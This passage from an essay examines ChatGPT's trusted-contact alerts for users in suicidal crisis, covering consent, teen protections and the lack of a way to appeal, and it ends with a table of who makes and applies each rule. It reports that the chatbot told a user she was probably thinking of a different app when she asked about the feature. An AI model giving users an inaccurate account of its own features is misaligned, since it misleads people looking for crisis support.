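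People therefore make the decision that intrudes most on Leo's life, which Ho would presumably welcome. But Leo never meets the reviewers, so he cannot plead with them or hear them explain themselves. He can do both with the friend who eventually calls him. Unlike the father's robot, the system puts Leo in touch with somebody who cares about him instead of taking that person's place. Leo also agreed in advance to this sort of alert, and he can remove the contact whenever he likes.

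His agreement protects him only if he had a fair chance to give it, and many users may not have had one. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) estimates that more than a million people a week discuss suicide and self-harm with ChatGPT. The app had never told the reporter, her editor or several other users about its trusted contacts feature. It did not tell a colleague who opened a new account either, and when she asked, the chatbot suggested she was thinking of a different app. The feature did not work in voice conversations. OpenAI said adoption was good but gave no figures.

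Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, told NPR it would be ideal to offer the feature to everyone before an emergency. That would also be better for autonomy, because people would choose calmly. OpenAI says the chatbot may suggest the feature to someone already in distress. The psychologist Jennifer Lockman doubts the feature will reach everybody, because people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden to others. OpenAI could reach more of them by alerting a relative without the user's consent, but it would then need another justification.

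For teenagers, parental authority provides some of that justification. OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* puts teenagers' safety first even when this conflicts with other goals, and says the model should neither condescend to them nor treat them as adults. Parents who have linked their account to their child's can receive an alert if there are signs of acute distress. Unlike adults, who pick their own contact, teenagers have not chosen the people who are alerted, and for some of them the parents are the cause of the distress.

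For an adult like Leo, the steps divide up as follows:

| Step | Who makes the rule | Who applies it to Leo | What Leo can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse instructions for self-harm | OpenAI | ChatGPT | Argue with ChatGPT, complain to OpenAI or look elsewhere |
| Redirect him to a helpline or suggest a break | OpenAI | ChatGPT | Ignore it or complain to OpenAI |
| Warn him that his contact may hear | OpenAI, once Leo has named a contact | Automated systems | Reach the contact first or remove them |
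| Alert his contact | OpenAI, once Leo has named a contact | Human reviewers | Explain himself to the contact or complain to OpenAI |

Any formal complaint in the last column goes to the company that made the rule. OpenAI admits that an alert may not reflect exactly what someone is going through, but its announcement describes no way to appeal against one. An appeal could not do much for Leo anyway, because nobody can make his friend forget the message, so the warning beforehand and the human review have to protect him. An outside body could still review a sample of alerts and refusals afterwards, hear from the people they affected, and make the company change a rule that wasn't working. A tribunal does something similar for hospital patients, and it can help later patients without having to act immediately.
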